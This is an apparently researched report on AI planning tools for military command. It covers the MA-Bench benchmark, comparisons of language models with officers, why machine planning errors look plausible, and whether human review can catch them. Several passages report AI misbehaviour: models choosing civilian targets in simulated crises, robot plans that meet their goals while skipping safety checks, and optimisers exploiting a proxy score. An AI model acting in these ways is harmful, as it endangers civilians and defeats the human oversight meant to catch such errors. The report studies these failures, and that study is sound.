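Simulators are still useful. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) describes adapting strategy games to help develop AI for command and control. Such games suit that purpose because a developer needs fast feedback more than perfect realism. Gallitelli accepts that planners need numerical models to judge whether a force is large enough for its task, and objects only to treating the output as a prediction. Simulators are particularly good at exposing plans that cannot work. If a simulation shows that 12 boats cannot move a battalion in an hour, the staff can check the boats' capacity and speed, and then drop the plan.

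Running every plan through the same flawed simulator can rank them correctly only if its errors affect every plan equally. In the bridge example, the helicopter landing depends on good weather more than the other two COAs do. A simulator without weather would overrate it most, and might rank it first on a night when the helicopters could not take off.

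## How complete is the planning of current language models?

The best of twenty current language models got 62% of the checklist items right on MA-Bench, a test of mission analysis released in October 2026. The models were best at repeating what the documents stated and worst at working out what the documents implied. Most of their failures were omissions. No human staff took the test, so it cannot show whether officers would have done better. A few smaller studies compare language models with people, but their results conflict.

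### Ten crises and 1,257 checklist items

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues built the test around ten invented crises in real places. In one, Operation Gulf Guardian, Russia and China veto a United Nations force to protect Cuban civilians, and the US president declares a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast. The staff must plan to protect civilians now and also prepare for a regime-change operation that nobody has yet authorised.

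A model receives the whole packet of documents in one prompt, including intelligence summaries, lists of each side's forces, legal annexes and the commander's first guidance. The longest packet has about 243,000 characters, or roughly 40,000 words. The model then writes a brief of up to 3,000 words under twelve headings, and the researchers discard anything over the limit before grading. A good brief has to point out that some reports in the packet are unconfirmed and some figures disagree.

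The pass/fail checklists have 74 to 170 items per crisis. The experts who wrote them sorted the items by the kind of reasoning each one needs:

- Stated facts (400 items): one document gives the answer outright, such as the declaration of the no-fly zone.
- Synthesis (406 items): the answer combines facts from several places.
- Inference (451 items): the answer is a planning judgment that no document states, such as how protecting civilians would weaken the Cuban regime's hold on power.

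Some inference items may be easier than the label suggests. One published example requires the brief to keep regime-change planning apart from the protection of civilians, "in fact and in perception", but the strategic context document in the packet makes the same point in the same phrase.

### How the score works

Each item has a weight. Missing a requirement worth 9 breaks the analysis, missing one worth 5 materially weakens it, and a requirement worth 2 is a useful extra. There are 1,100 requirements of this kind. The other 157 items name specific mistakes, which cost 5 points if the staff could recover from them and 9 if they are critical. The score is

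(weights of requirements met − weights of mistakes made) / total weight of all requirements

Suppose a checklist has five requirements, worth 9, 9, 5, 5 and 2 points, for a total of 30. A brief meets one of the 9-point requirements and both 5-point requirements, which gives it 19 points. It also makes one mistake with a 5-point penalty, which lowers its total to 14. Its score is 14/30, or 0.47, compared with 0.63 without the mistake.

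A perfect brief scores 1 and a blank page scores 0. A brief that makes enough mistakes can score below zero.

The 62% is the unweighted share of all items right, counting each avoided mistake as right. A blank page would score about 12% on this measure because it would avoid all 157 mistakes. Excluding avoided mistakes, the top model met 59% of the requirements. The twenty models rank in nearly the same order on the weighted score and the simple percentage.

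### What the models included and what they left out

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came first with a weighted score of 0.574, followed by Grok 4.6 (0.540), Claude Opus 5 (0.514) and GLM-5.3 (0.505). Gemma 4 31B came last with 0.302. The margin of error is about 0.08 either way, so models with close scores could easily swap places, but the difference between first and last is too large to be explained by that margin. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest mistakes, 3.1 per brief, but came fifth overall. A commander who worried more about false statements than omissions might prefer it to Muse Spark 1.3.

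Claude Fable 5.1 lost points because its content filter cut off all its briefs on one crisis and four of five on another. The researchers graded the unfinished briefs as they were. Excluding them would have raised the model's score from 0.428 to 0.510, level with Claude Opus 5. Counting them is reasonable, since a headquarters would have the same problem if its planning software stopped in mid-sentence.

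The detailed breakdown combines results from sixteen of the models, excluding four smaller or older ones that the researchers ran for comparison. The sixteen met 58% of the requirements that a document stated outright, 49% of those that needed synthesis and 33% of those that needed inference. Every model showed the same decline. The models also met 57% of the critically important requirements and 37% of those one level lower in importance.

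Results also varied by planning step:

| Step | Requirements met | Listed mistakes made |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints and restraints | 71.9% | 21.2% |
| Higher mission and intent | 66.2% | 22.3% |
| Restated mission | 54.9% | 25.3% |
| Known facts | 49.0% | 44.4% |
| Operational environment and threat | 47.5% | 27.3% |
| Risk | 45.8% | 23.6% |
| Assumptions | 42.3% | 29.3% |
| Specified, implied and essential tasks | 41.5% | 22.4% |
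| Force and resource analysis | 40.9% | 28.4% |
| Objectives and criteria for comparing COAs | 39.1% | 37.3% |
| Decision points and places to watch | 38.0% | 59.3% |
| Information the commander needs | 30.7% | 14.8% |

The highest and lowest figures in the right-hand column are unreliable, because 59.3% comes from a single checklist item and 14.8% from two. The requirements column is based on much more data. The models did well when they could copy a rule from the order, and badly when they had to anticipate a decision the commander would face later. If the bridge mission followed the same pattern, a model would probably record the ban on shelling the town. It would be more likely to omit that, before sending the boats across, the commander must know whether the enemy reserve has moved.

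A model that records a restraint may still propose a plan that breaks it. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three older models choose actions in 90 simulated crises. Each sometimes selected civilian targets, which the law of war forbids. MA-Bench ends before anyone proposes a course of action, so it cannot detect whether a model's plan would break a restraint.

To see how the models failed, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran a keyword search on the grader's explanations for 31,882 unmet requirements. The search classed 60% of these failures as outright omissions, 8% as incomplete and less than 2% as incorrect or unsupported. It could not classify 28%.

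The high share of omissions is partly a result of the method. Each requirement tests whether something is in the brief, so models usually fail one by leaving that thing out. The grader is also not given the source documents, so a false statement does not lower the score unless a checklist item covers it. The figure of less than 2% therefore does not mean that the models' statements were 98% accurate.

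One graded item in Gulf Guardian, worth 5 points, requires the brief to name seven governments that have offered help or might take in refugees. A table in the packet lists them. The first brief by Claude Opus 5 cites the relevant paragraph three times but fails the item because it refers only to "willing regional partners". Another of the model's briefs on the same crisis names all seven, so the model could evidently find the names but didn't always include them.

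A planner might need a minute to fix this omission, since the citation leads to the right paragraph. A second omission in the same brief is more serious. The brief lists the regime's weaknesses in one section and recommends releasing evidence of the killings in another, but never explains how protecting civilians would weaken the regime. That explanation is worth 9 points, and a planner could not look it up.

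The models made 27% of the mistakes listed on the checklists, or about four per brief, of which about two were critical. One such mistake is reporting as fact that an Iranian proxy carried out an attack when the intelligence summary assigns this only moderate confidence. Mistakes were most common in the section on known facts, where the models made 44% of those listed.

### How much the word limit matters

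Each crisis has about 110 requirements, so the 3,000-word limit on briefs leaves only about 27 words for each requirement. Without the limit, eighteen of the twenty models scored higher, and the average gain was 0.098. Claude Opus 5 rose from 0.514 to 0.699 and took first place. The limit therefore accounted for more than a third of the credit it had missed.

The limit is still defensible, because commanders don't want to read 7,000 words, and deciding what to leave out is part of a staff officer's job. But the main results measure both how well the models analyze a problem and how well they choose what to include. A headquarters that had software write a long working paper and officers cut it down might lose fewer points than the main results suggest. Even the long briefs were far from complete, though, and the models' weakest steps were the same in the 285 briefs that never reached the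 limit.

More computation did not reliably improve scores. The researchers ran five models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning text a model generates before it answers. No score changed by more than 0.08, and some models did slightly worse with more effort.

### Can another AI model grade the briefs?

GPT-5.6 graded each brief against the full checklist and quoted evidence for every item it marked as failed. Its verdicts matched the majority verdict of four human planners 78% of the time. After correction for chance, its agreement with them was 0.54, compared with an average of 0.43 between two planners.

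Those figures probably overstate how well the grader did by a little. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tried five combinations of model and instructions, and chose the best one using the same sample of verdicts. Comparing the grader with the majority also favours it, because the majority verdict of four planners is steadier than the verdict of one. In a fairer test, they compared each planner with the majority of the other three, then compared GPT-5.6 with the same majorities. The planners averaged 0.52 and GPT-5.6 averaged 0.46, so it was slightly worse than a human grader.

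Changing the grader affects the scores but barely affects the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded every brief and produced almost the same order. On a smaller set, GPT-5.6 gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 0.530, while Claude Opus 5 gave it 0.638. None of the three graders favoured models from its own company by more than 0.03. A different grader could therefore have raised the headline 62% noticeably for the same briefs.

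The rate of mistakes is the least certain of the main results. In the sample the planners graded, they reached a clear majority on 22 verdicts about critical mistakes. The grader, GPT-5.6, recorded the mistake in ten of these cases, and the planners' majority recorded it in two. Confusing wording may explain part of the gap, and the researchers corrected thirteen items before the main grading. If the planners were right, the models made far fewer critical mistakes than the published rate suggests. The omission results are more reliable because the grader and the planners agreed much more closely on requirements.

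### Why 62% says nothing about human staffs

The study has no human-written briefs, so nobody knows what a good staff would score. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that real planning packets are too sensitive to use, and that they chose to spend their experts' time on checklists rather than briefs. The best model would be ahead of human teams that averaged 0.45 under the same word limit, but far behind teams that averaged 0.80.

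Human teams would probably score below 1, because the experts had no word limit when they compiled the checklists, the grader gives no partial credit, and planners often disagree about whether a brief meets an item.

The 62% also can't be compared with the 97% from DASH 3, because DASH 3 counts whole courses of action and MA-Bench counts individual points within a document. If a brief had to meet every critically important requirement to pass, probably none would pass, since each crisis has about 48 such requirements and the models met 57% of them.

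MA-Bench covers one step of one country's planning process, in ten crises. A model that is poor at listing the commander's information needs might still be good at proposing a flanking attack, or the reverse. The researchers have published the packets, checklists and graded briefs, so outsiders can check their work. But future models may train on the published answers, which could account for part of any higher score next year.

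Three of the four authors work for Scale AI, which sells AI to the US military. Drinkall lists two of its products: Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 model for planning and generating courses of action, and Thunderforge, a planning and wargaming system built with Anduril and Microsoft. Wilcox and Metcalf describe officers using a third, Donovan, on a classified network at the US Army War College. Scale AI could gain from a test that shows off-the-shelf models falling short, especially since MA-Bench can also grade complete planning systems like those the company sells. Meta, which makes the winning model, Muse Spark, bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025. Neither connection shows that the results are wrong, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also ranked Muse Spark first when it graded the briefs. An independent repeat of the test with human briefs would be more convincing.

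### Studies that put models beside people

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis, 2026) is the clearest direct comparison with officers and the only one here from a peer-reviewed journal. The study gave three LLMs and six officers (two second lieutenants, two captains and two colonels) ten battle scenarios, with names, dates and places removed so that the models could not simply recall the history. Everyone answered the same questions about resources, plans and consequences. Coders then checked the answers against 30 facts per scenario, without knowing which came from a model.

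The measure was F1, which combines the share of a participant's statements that were correct with the share of the 30 facts that the participant found. The best officer, a captain, scored 0.893 and the best model, Claude 3.7, scored 0.874. The colonels averaged 0.879 and the second lieutenants 0.848. Claude took about 56 seconds per scenario. The second lieutenants took two hours and 40 minutes, and the colonels roughly an hour.

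The gap between the captain and Claude is too small to mean much. Figures in an earlier preprint of the study, *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (2025), show that the captain found about nine more of the 300 facts than Claude did. Doumanas and colleagues ran no significance tests and say that close scores do not establish equivalence. With two officers at each rank, the study also can't show how much colonels or captains differ among themselves.

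The answer key is a bigger problem. The scenarios came from a website for miniature wargamers, and the preprint's list of "historical battles" includes a NATO-Warsaw Pact clash in northern Germany in 1977, which never happened. For that scenario, the "correct" outcome can only be what the game's designers or the researchers thought would happen, so an officer with a better plan would earn no credit for it. All nine participants picked the right winner in all ten scenarios, which suggests the outcomes were fairly easy to guess from the material.

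The two versions of the study also give different accounts of how the researchers chose which answers to score. Each model ran every scenario five times, and the researchers scored only the fifth run. The preprint says they used it because it was consistently more coherent and complete. The published article says they had chosen it before the experiments began. If they chose it after seeing the answers, the models had an advantage. Each run started in a fresh session, so there is no obvious reason for the fifth to be better than the first.

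Doumanas and colleagues also judged the quality of the reasoning, and rated Claude above the officers at tracing second- and third-order consequences. This seems to contradict MA-Bench's finding that models are poor at looking ahead. The results may differ because Doumanas and colleagues explicitly asked for such consequences one stage at a time, while in MA-Bench models must write a whole brief at once. A staff might therefore get better results by questioning a model step by step. But the ratings were verbal labels such as "outstanding", so they are much weaker evidence than the fact counts.

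The remaining studies, like MA-Bench, are preprints. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) tested how well three LLMs and three groups of people could model an opponent's thinking in a wargame. The professional group scored 85.7 and the elite group 85.5. The best LLM, DeepSeek R1, scored nearly 29 points below the non-expert group, the weakest of the three. The professionals were not necessarily serving officers, so the study compares LLMs with skilled people rather than with a military staff.

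Doumanas and colleagues also tested DeepSeek R1, which scored within about four points of the second lieutenants. The scales differ, so the two gaps can't be compared directly. Still, the same model looked close to junior officers at stating facts about a battle and far below ordinary people at working out what an opponent was thinking, and a planner needs both skills. Both results are for models from early 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

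Two of the studies suggest that language models are weak at reasoning about terrain. Doumanas and colleagues found that officers were better than the models at judging lines of sight and chokepoints, and *WARBENCH*, which uses 136 scenarios from wars since 1945, reports that open-source models reason much worse when the terrain is complex. *Mil-SCORE* (2026) tests this skill more directly, with over 100 expert-written questions that require a model to combine training orders with more than 50 maps. However, all the maps come from a single training scenario, so a model that scores well might not do as well on other terrain.

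## Why do machine planning errors look plausible?

Machine planning errors look plausible because the plans that contain them are usually sensible given the information the software had. For example, software with no information about cloud can reasonably choose a weapon whose sensors don't work through it. Developers also find and remove the obvious errors first, so the errors that reach an officer tend to be subtle.

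### The weather errors in DASH 2

After DASH 2, the sprint in which software matched weapons to targets, Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the software's courses of action (COAs) would not have worked. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, when cloud can hide the heat the weapon homes in on. Breaking Defense reports a similar example of the software choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the conditions.

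These reports and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* all come from remarks at one conference, so they amount to one officer's account. General Claude mentioned weather only as an example. The Air Force does not appear to have published a list of the errors, so it is unclear how many involved weather.

In General Claude's example, the weapon and the target both exist, and the weapon would work on a clear day. The War Zone's headline calls the errors hallucinations, though that word usually means an invention, such as a weapon the force doesn't own. General Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which he thought was too short for developers to include every relevant factor and check.

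An invented example shows why the result looks normal. Two targets are worth 10 and 6 points. An infrared weapon has a 0.8 chance of destroying the first and a 0.7 chance of destroying the second. For a radar-guided weapon, the chances are 0.6 and 0.5. An optimiser looks for the plan that leaves the lowest expected value of surviving targets. Suppose cloud cuts the infrared weapon's chance to 0.1 against either target and leaves the radar-guided weapon unaffected:

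| Plan | Value left, clear sky | Value left, cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared at first target, radar-guided at second | 5 | 12 |
| Radar-guided at first target, infrared at second | 5.8 | 9.4 |

In any weather, an optimiser without weather data recommends the plan in the top row and shows that it would leave 5 of the 16 points. The plan puts the better weapon on the more valuable target, as an officer would expect. On a cloudy day, swapping the weapons would leave 2.6 fewer points, but even the best plan would leave 9.4. The false figure may do more harm than the wrong pairing, because a commander who knew the true one might wait for the sky to clear.

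### Obvious errors disappear first

A list of permitted weapons stops software from sending a tank on an air mission, but it doesn't stop the software from choosing an infrared weapon for use in cloud. With that error, the aircraft still takes off, reaches the target and releases the weapon on time, and nothing goes visibly wrong until the weapon misses.

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) measured this kind of error by having six large language models plan 100 cooking tasks for a simulated household robot. The simulator distinguished immediate failures, which block the next step, from latent failures, which don't. Trying to chop a lettuce that is still in the fridge is an immediate failure. Cutting salad on a board that has just held raw chicken is a latent one, because every step works but the salad is unsafe. Between 29% and 56% of plans contained at least one latent failure, depending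 on the model.

The researchers also tried letting GPT-5.4 see the result of each step before it chose the next. With one such method, immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The feedback gave no warning of latent failures, and replanning added steps that could cause more of them. Planning in a kitchen is very different from planning an air war, but developers who spend two weeks fixing visible failures could end up with the same pattern.

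A faulty plan can also look good because nearly everything else in it is right. In *DeepPlanning* (2026), a test of travel and shopping plans, models often met most of the individual requirements, yet the best model's travel plans were fully correct only 35.0% of the time. One scheduling conflict or an overspent budget was enough to make a plan fail. If a plan has 20 independent requirements and the software meets each 95% of the time, its plans will miss an average of one requirement each, and only 36% of them will meet all 20.

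The faults themselves have at least five causes:

| Cause | Example | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Missing factor | The software has no weather data | Optimisers and LLMs |
| Wrong or stale data | The database lists a boat with a torn hull as usable | Optimisers and LLMs |
| Omission | Nobody has orders to hold the bridge after its capture | Mainly LLMs |
| Uncertain report treated as fact | "Probably in the barn" becomes "in the barn" | LLMs; optimisers if someone enters the report as certain |
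| Score that only approximates success | The plan fires every missile because saving one earns nothing | Mainly optimisers; LLMs if developers train or choose them by such a score |

The weather errors in DASH 2 are consistent with software that didn't include weather as a factor, but an LLM that was given the forecast and failed to use it could have produced the same plan. The vendors don't appear to have published their methods, so it's hard to tell which happened.

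### Missing factors

An optimiser can account for cloud only if someone has included it in the formula. An LLM's training data probably included the fact that cloud interferes with infrared sensors, but the LLM still needs current weather information and has to take the cloud into account when it chooses the weapon.

An LLM may overlook a factor even when the instructions include it. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, added one-sentence restrictions to standard planning tests and found that they consistently halved the performance of four LLMs. The study tested LLMs both on writing plans themselves and on translating the problem into a formal language for a solver. A line in the prompt saying that infrared weapons won't work today might therefore not stop an LLM from planning to use them, whereas an optimiser given the same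 rule as a formal condition would apply it every time.

The result also suggests that high scores on standard tests overstate how well LLMs can plan, since those tests are simpler than real situations. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle added restrictions better.

### Wrong or stale data

Suppose the brigade's database lists 12 boats, but two tore their hulls last night and nobody has updated the record. The scheduling program calculates that a battalion of 600 can cross in an hour and 40 minutes. With ten boats, the crossing takes two hours. The program's arithmetic is correct, and a planner who repeats the calculation with the same database will get the same wrong answer.

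In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how well LLMs with access to an optimisation solver deal with this problem. They gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses and routing vehicles, with records that were incomplete or out of date. In one task, a vehicle's return deadline was 11:40 in the records, but the actual deadline that day was 10:00. A simulated human operator knew the current facts and answered questions about them.

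When the models had all the facts from the start, their first plans were unworkable on 5% to 28% of tasks. This rose to between 58% and 98% when they had to ask for the facts. The solver could find good plans, but the models often gave it the wrong problem.

The models also had trouble telling which facts mattered. Tang and colleagues paired facts that changed the best plan with similar-sounding facts that didn't, such as another vehicle's earlier return time. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the important facts and 32% to 41% of the unimportant ones. On the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model overall, asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the important facts.

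These figures don't predict how often real plans would fail. The researchers chose the hidden facts so that a plan made without them would usually be wrong. The operator also refused to answer open questions such as "any other constraints?", whereas a staff officer can ask such questions and expect useful answers. The difference between the two conditions is better evidence, because the same models performed the same tasks in both.

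Optimisers are especially prone to errors that make a weapon look too good, because they pick the option with the best numbers. Suppose ten types of weapon all have a true kill probability of 0.6, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.68. An optimiser that picks the weapon with the highest estimate will therefore usually overestimate its kill probability, even though the estimates are right on average.

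Historical data can mislead software in a similar way. David Ware, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a targeting model trained on historical data will be biased towards it. For example, if most of the strikes in that data took place under clear desert skies, the model might learn that infrared weapons nearly always work.

### Omissions

An optimiser fills in a value for every variable in its formula. If one condition is that a unit must hold the bridge, the optimiser either assigns one or reports that it can't. Nothing forces an LLM to meet that condition, so it can write a well-organised order with all five paragraphs and still leave the bridge unguarded.

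Omissions were the most common failures in MA-Bench, the test of mission analysis by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues. For example, a brief that Claude Opus 5 wrote on the Cuban crisis sensibly told the commander to find out whether the aircraft carrier Nimitz and an amphibious force would be available. The test's checklist also required the brief to ask whether the forces for a landing and for regime change were ready, and to link the question to the recommendation the commander would have to make to national leaders. A reader would see a reasonable question in the right section and no sign that part of it was missing.

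Omissions aren't the most common error in every test. In *PlanningBench* (2026), which uses planning tasks with verifiable answers, wrong calculations and assignments made up 61% to 84% of failures, depending on the model, and omitted requirements only 4% to 20%. The results probably differ because MA-Bench mostly checks whether a brief contains particular points, while PlanningBench sets problems in which a complete answer can still have the wrong numbers. A COA needs both the right contents and the right numbers, so planning software could fail in either way.

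### Uncertain reports treated as facts

Suppose a drone operator reports a 60% chance that the first target in the weather example, a missile launcher, is in a particular barn. If it isn't there, the weapon will miss. On a clear day, the infrared weapon's chance of destroying the launcher is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. If someone records the barn as the launcher's known position, the optimiser will use 0.8. It will calculate that its plan leaves an expected 5 points, when the true figure is 8.2. Swapping the weapons would also leave 8.2.

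Analysts can avoid this by giving the optimiser the lower probability. When an LLM summarises a long report or copies a location into a form for a solver, it can drop the word "probably" without anyone deciding to remove it. The officer who reads the plan then sees an estimated location as a grid reference with no sign of doubt.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that models made 35% of the listed mistakes when a single document plainly stated the correct position, compared with 21% when the models had to infer it. This suggests that stating the correct position in the source documents doesn't reliably prevent the mistake. But the 35% comes from only seven checklist items, and the grader was less reliable on mistakes than on omissions.

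LLMs can also treat their own guesses as facts. *ACCORD* (2026) examined 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini on each of two tests, one of household tasks and one of tasks in software applications. In eight runs on the first test and 11 on the second, the model acted without obtaining information it needed. It tended to skip this step when it already had a confident expectation, even one that nothing in the current situation supported. In the same way, an LLM trained on text about many bridges might assume that a particular bridge can carry tanks.

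### Scores that only approximate success

The weapon assignment formula scores a plan by how much it reduces the value of surviving targets. Firing another weapon can never make that score worse, so nothing in the formula favours keeping one back. Suppose the force in the weather example has a second radar-guided weapon. On a clear day, the optimiser will assign both radar-guided weapons to the first target and the infrared weapon to the second. The extra weapon reduces the expected surviving value by 1.6 points. If another target worth 10 points appeared an hour later, the same weapon would have reduced that target's expected surviving value by 6 points.

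The optimiser's plan looks plausible because assigning two weapons to one target is a common precaution and the displayed score improves from 5 to 3.4. To see the problem, an officer would have to know that the plan left no weapons in reserve and that another target was likely.

LLMs don't usually calculate a score while they write a plan, but developers use scores to train and compare them. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 23 LLMs on plans for robots. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first at producing valid plans, failing on only 0.4% of tasks, but it produced dangerous plans on 28.7% of tasks. Some of the models' dangerous plans achieved the stated goal but left out a safety check.

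### How human errors differ

Human planners make mistakes for other reasons. In DASH 3, officers under stress forgot or misremembered what they had read in the briefing. Colonel John Ohlund told Breaking Defense that "the computer does not forget," which is true of a database. An LLM, however, can fail to use a fact in its prompt, an error that *ACCORD* classes as "overlooked" information.

Human lapses also tend to vary from one crew to the next. Suppose ten crews plan the same strike on a cloudy day, and each has a one-in-five chance of forgetting about the cloud. On average, two crews will choose the infrared weapon, and their disagreement with the other eight gives the commander a reason to ask questions. Software with no weather data will choose the infrared weapon in every COA that treats it as the best option. If the software produces 300 COAs, their agreement may look like confirmation,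 even though none of them accounts for the cloud.

The software's fault does more damage while nobody notices it, but it is easier to fix. Suppose the crews and the software each plan 100 strikes in cloudy weather. The crews will make the mistake about 20 times, and reminders may reduce that number but probably won't bring it to zero. The software will make the mistake on every strike until someone corrects it, and then stop. It will make fewer mistakes than the crews only if someone corrects it before it has planned about 20 strikes.

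The contrast is weaker in practice. Officers who trained together can overlook the same things, such as the time drones spend on maintenance, an omission that CADET's checks exposed. LLMs can also give different answers to the same request, as Claude Opus 5 did with the partner governments in MA-Bench. Running an LLM several times and comparing the results may therefore expose some omissions, but not one that the model makes every time.

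Correcting the fault also requires someone to say what it is. Tang and colleagues recorded 19 people playing the operator in 79 sessions with a planning LLM. In 43% of their replies to a wrong plan, the participants rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. They weren't experts in the tasks, but a hurried officer might also reject a COA without explaining that the sky is overcast, and the software might then include infrared weapons in the next one.

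A correction to an LLM may not last, either. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that generative models change constantly, so it is not enough to test a system once and then use it indefinitely. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of release. A prompt that stopped one model from ignoring the weather might not work on its replacement.

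### Will these errors disappear as the software improves?

In response to the weather errors, General Claude said that later versions would take such factors into account and that developers would get more than two weeks to write a tool for real operations. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist who worked on the sprints, said in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* that the tools weren't perfect, but that two weeks had been enough to convince operators the tools were better than current methods.

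Further development can fix an error caused by a missing factor once somebody has identified that factor. To fix the weather error, developers need a forecast, a table of how each sensor performs in each kind of weather, and a rule that connects the two. None of this requires a scientific breakthrough. But each fix deals with one factor, and the next missing factor may be smoke, dust or a heat source beside the target. Development reduces the number of missing factors, but nobody can confirm that all of them have been identified.

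Better instructions can reduce some faults without a new rule for each. Lu and colleagues told models to predict the effects of each action, check for hazards and revise the action if necessary. This cut GPT-5.4's latent failures by 69% and Claude Opus 4.6's by 72%. When they tested the parts separately on GPT-5.4, the instruction to check for hazards halved latent failures, while the instruction to track the kitchen's state made no difference. With the full instructions, 17% of GPT-5.4's plans still contained a latent failure.

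Omissions should also become less common as models improve, though progress so far has been modest. On MA-Bench, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.485 and the older GPT-5.4 scored 0.370. A program that checks each plan against a list could catch an omission such as an unguarded bridge every time, but only if the list includes it.

Correcting wrong data is mostly up to the people who keep the records, because no planning program can account for a torn hull that nobody has reported. Major General Michele Edmondson, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for communications and cyber systems, told the same 2025 conference that the service struggled with data integrity and with combining its data. A better model may still produce better questions, and GPT-6.1 Sol had the fewest unworkable first plans in the tests by Tang and colleagues.

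Developers can stop software from hiding the uncertainty in reports. For example, a form could require a probability for every enemy position, and the solver could use it in its calculations. The officer would then see that the launcher is only 60% likely to be in the barn.

Scores are the hardest of the five causes to remove. Developers can add a penalty for each missile fired, but someone still has to decide how much a missile is worth at the time, which depends on what the commander expects to happen next. A more powerful optimiser doesn't help with that decision. It searches more plans, so it is more likely to find one that scores well because of something the formula left out.

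## Can officers catch the errors in the time they have?

Officers do catch errors in machine-made plans, but the main military experiments on human oversight of AI don't show what share they catch. Checking can also use up much of the time the software saves.

Officials say the safeguard is human review, since operators make the final decisions. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports warnings at a Washington hearing that people may not be able to confirm the software's output fast enough. A related fear is that people will approve whatever the machine proposes. Three experiments with soldiers and cadets found less of this than many people expect, but the participants were judging aircraft, strikes and strangers who might be armed, which is easier than checking a plan.

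### How long does a check take?

Two of the DASH 2 vendors each produced more than 6,000 options in an hour. At two minutes per option, an officer would need more than 200 hours to check one vendor's output, and so would have to rely on the software's ranking for most of the options.

A short list is easier to check. If the software drafts three courses of action in seconds and an officer spends two minutes checking each, a task that took a human staff 16 minutes takes about six, which is less than three times as fast. If each check takes five minutes and 20 seconds, the software saves no time.

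Two minutes may be enough to check a battle manager's COA, but not a brigade's synchronization matrix. The retired officer who edited CADET's plans spent about 20 minutes on each. For a plan with 500 entries, that is 2.4 seconds per entry, which is long enough to notice something odd but not to recalculate a travel time.

How thorough the check needs to be depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose 70% of a tool's COAs are viable, and an officer accepts the first one that passes the check. If the officer never rejects a good COA, the results are:

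| Share of bad COAs that the check catches | Chance that the accepted COA is bad |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 95% | 2% |

A better tool reduces the risk. If 97% of its COAs are viable, a check that catches only half the bad ones leaves a 1.5% chance of accepting a bad COA. But the officer will see about 32 good COAs for every bad one, and it's hard to keep looking carefully for something so rare.

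Officers also reject some good COAs by mistake. Of 1,000 COAs from the better tool, 30 are bad. An officer who catches 80% of those and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones will reject 24 bad COAs and about 49 good ones. About two-thirds of these rejections will be mistakes, and an officer who learns this may stop objecting.

### Do military users trust AI too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject one even when it is sound. Both can be deadly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after dismissing correct information from the ship's combat system.

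In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. In most trials they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same test in 2022, all of whom had attended university and were 25 or younger.

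In the easier trials, when the AI was wrong, the cadets changed their answer to match it about 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. These figures adjust for age, sex, practice scores and experience with AI. The raw figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are lower because they are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the AI was right.

The cadets were less easily misled, but it isn't clear why. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and training in AI, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. The statistical adjustment should remove some of that difference, but anyone who knew they were guessing had good reason to take advice.

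The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers told them the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6% when the researchers said testing was still under way. The advice was equally likely to be right or wrong in both cases, so the claim about testing gave the cadets no useful information. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to how often they changed their answers.

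Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials, and conclude that people were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The numbers don't support this very well. The AI should have been right in about 258 of the 516 easier trials where it gave advice. The cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those 258, which is 44.4% of the 516. But in many of the 229, their first answer was probably right and they had no reason to change it. If the cadets were as accurate as they had been during practice, they already agreed with the AI in about 199 of the 229. That leaves 59 trials where the AI was right and their first answer was wrong, and they rejected the good advice in only about 30 of them.

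*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, provides stronger evidence of algorithm aversion. They built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested its effect on strike decisions in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Aversion was strongest when a strike would cause high collateral damage, according to the abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

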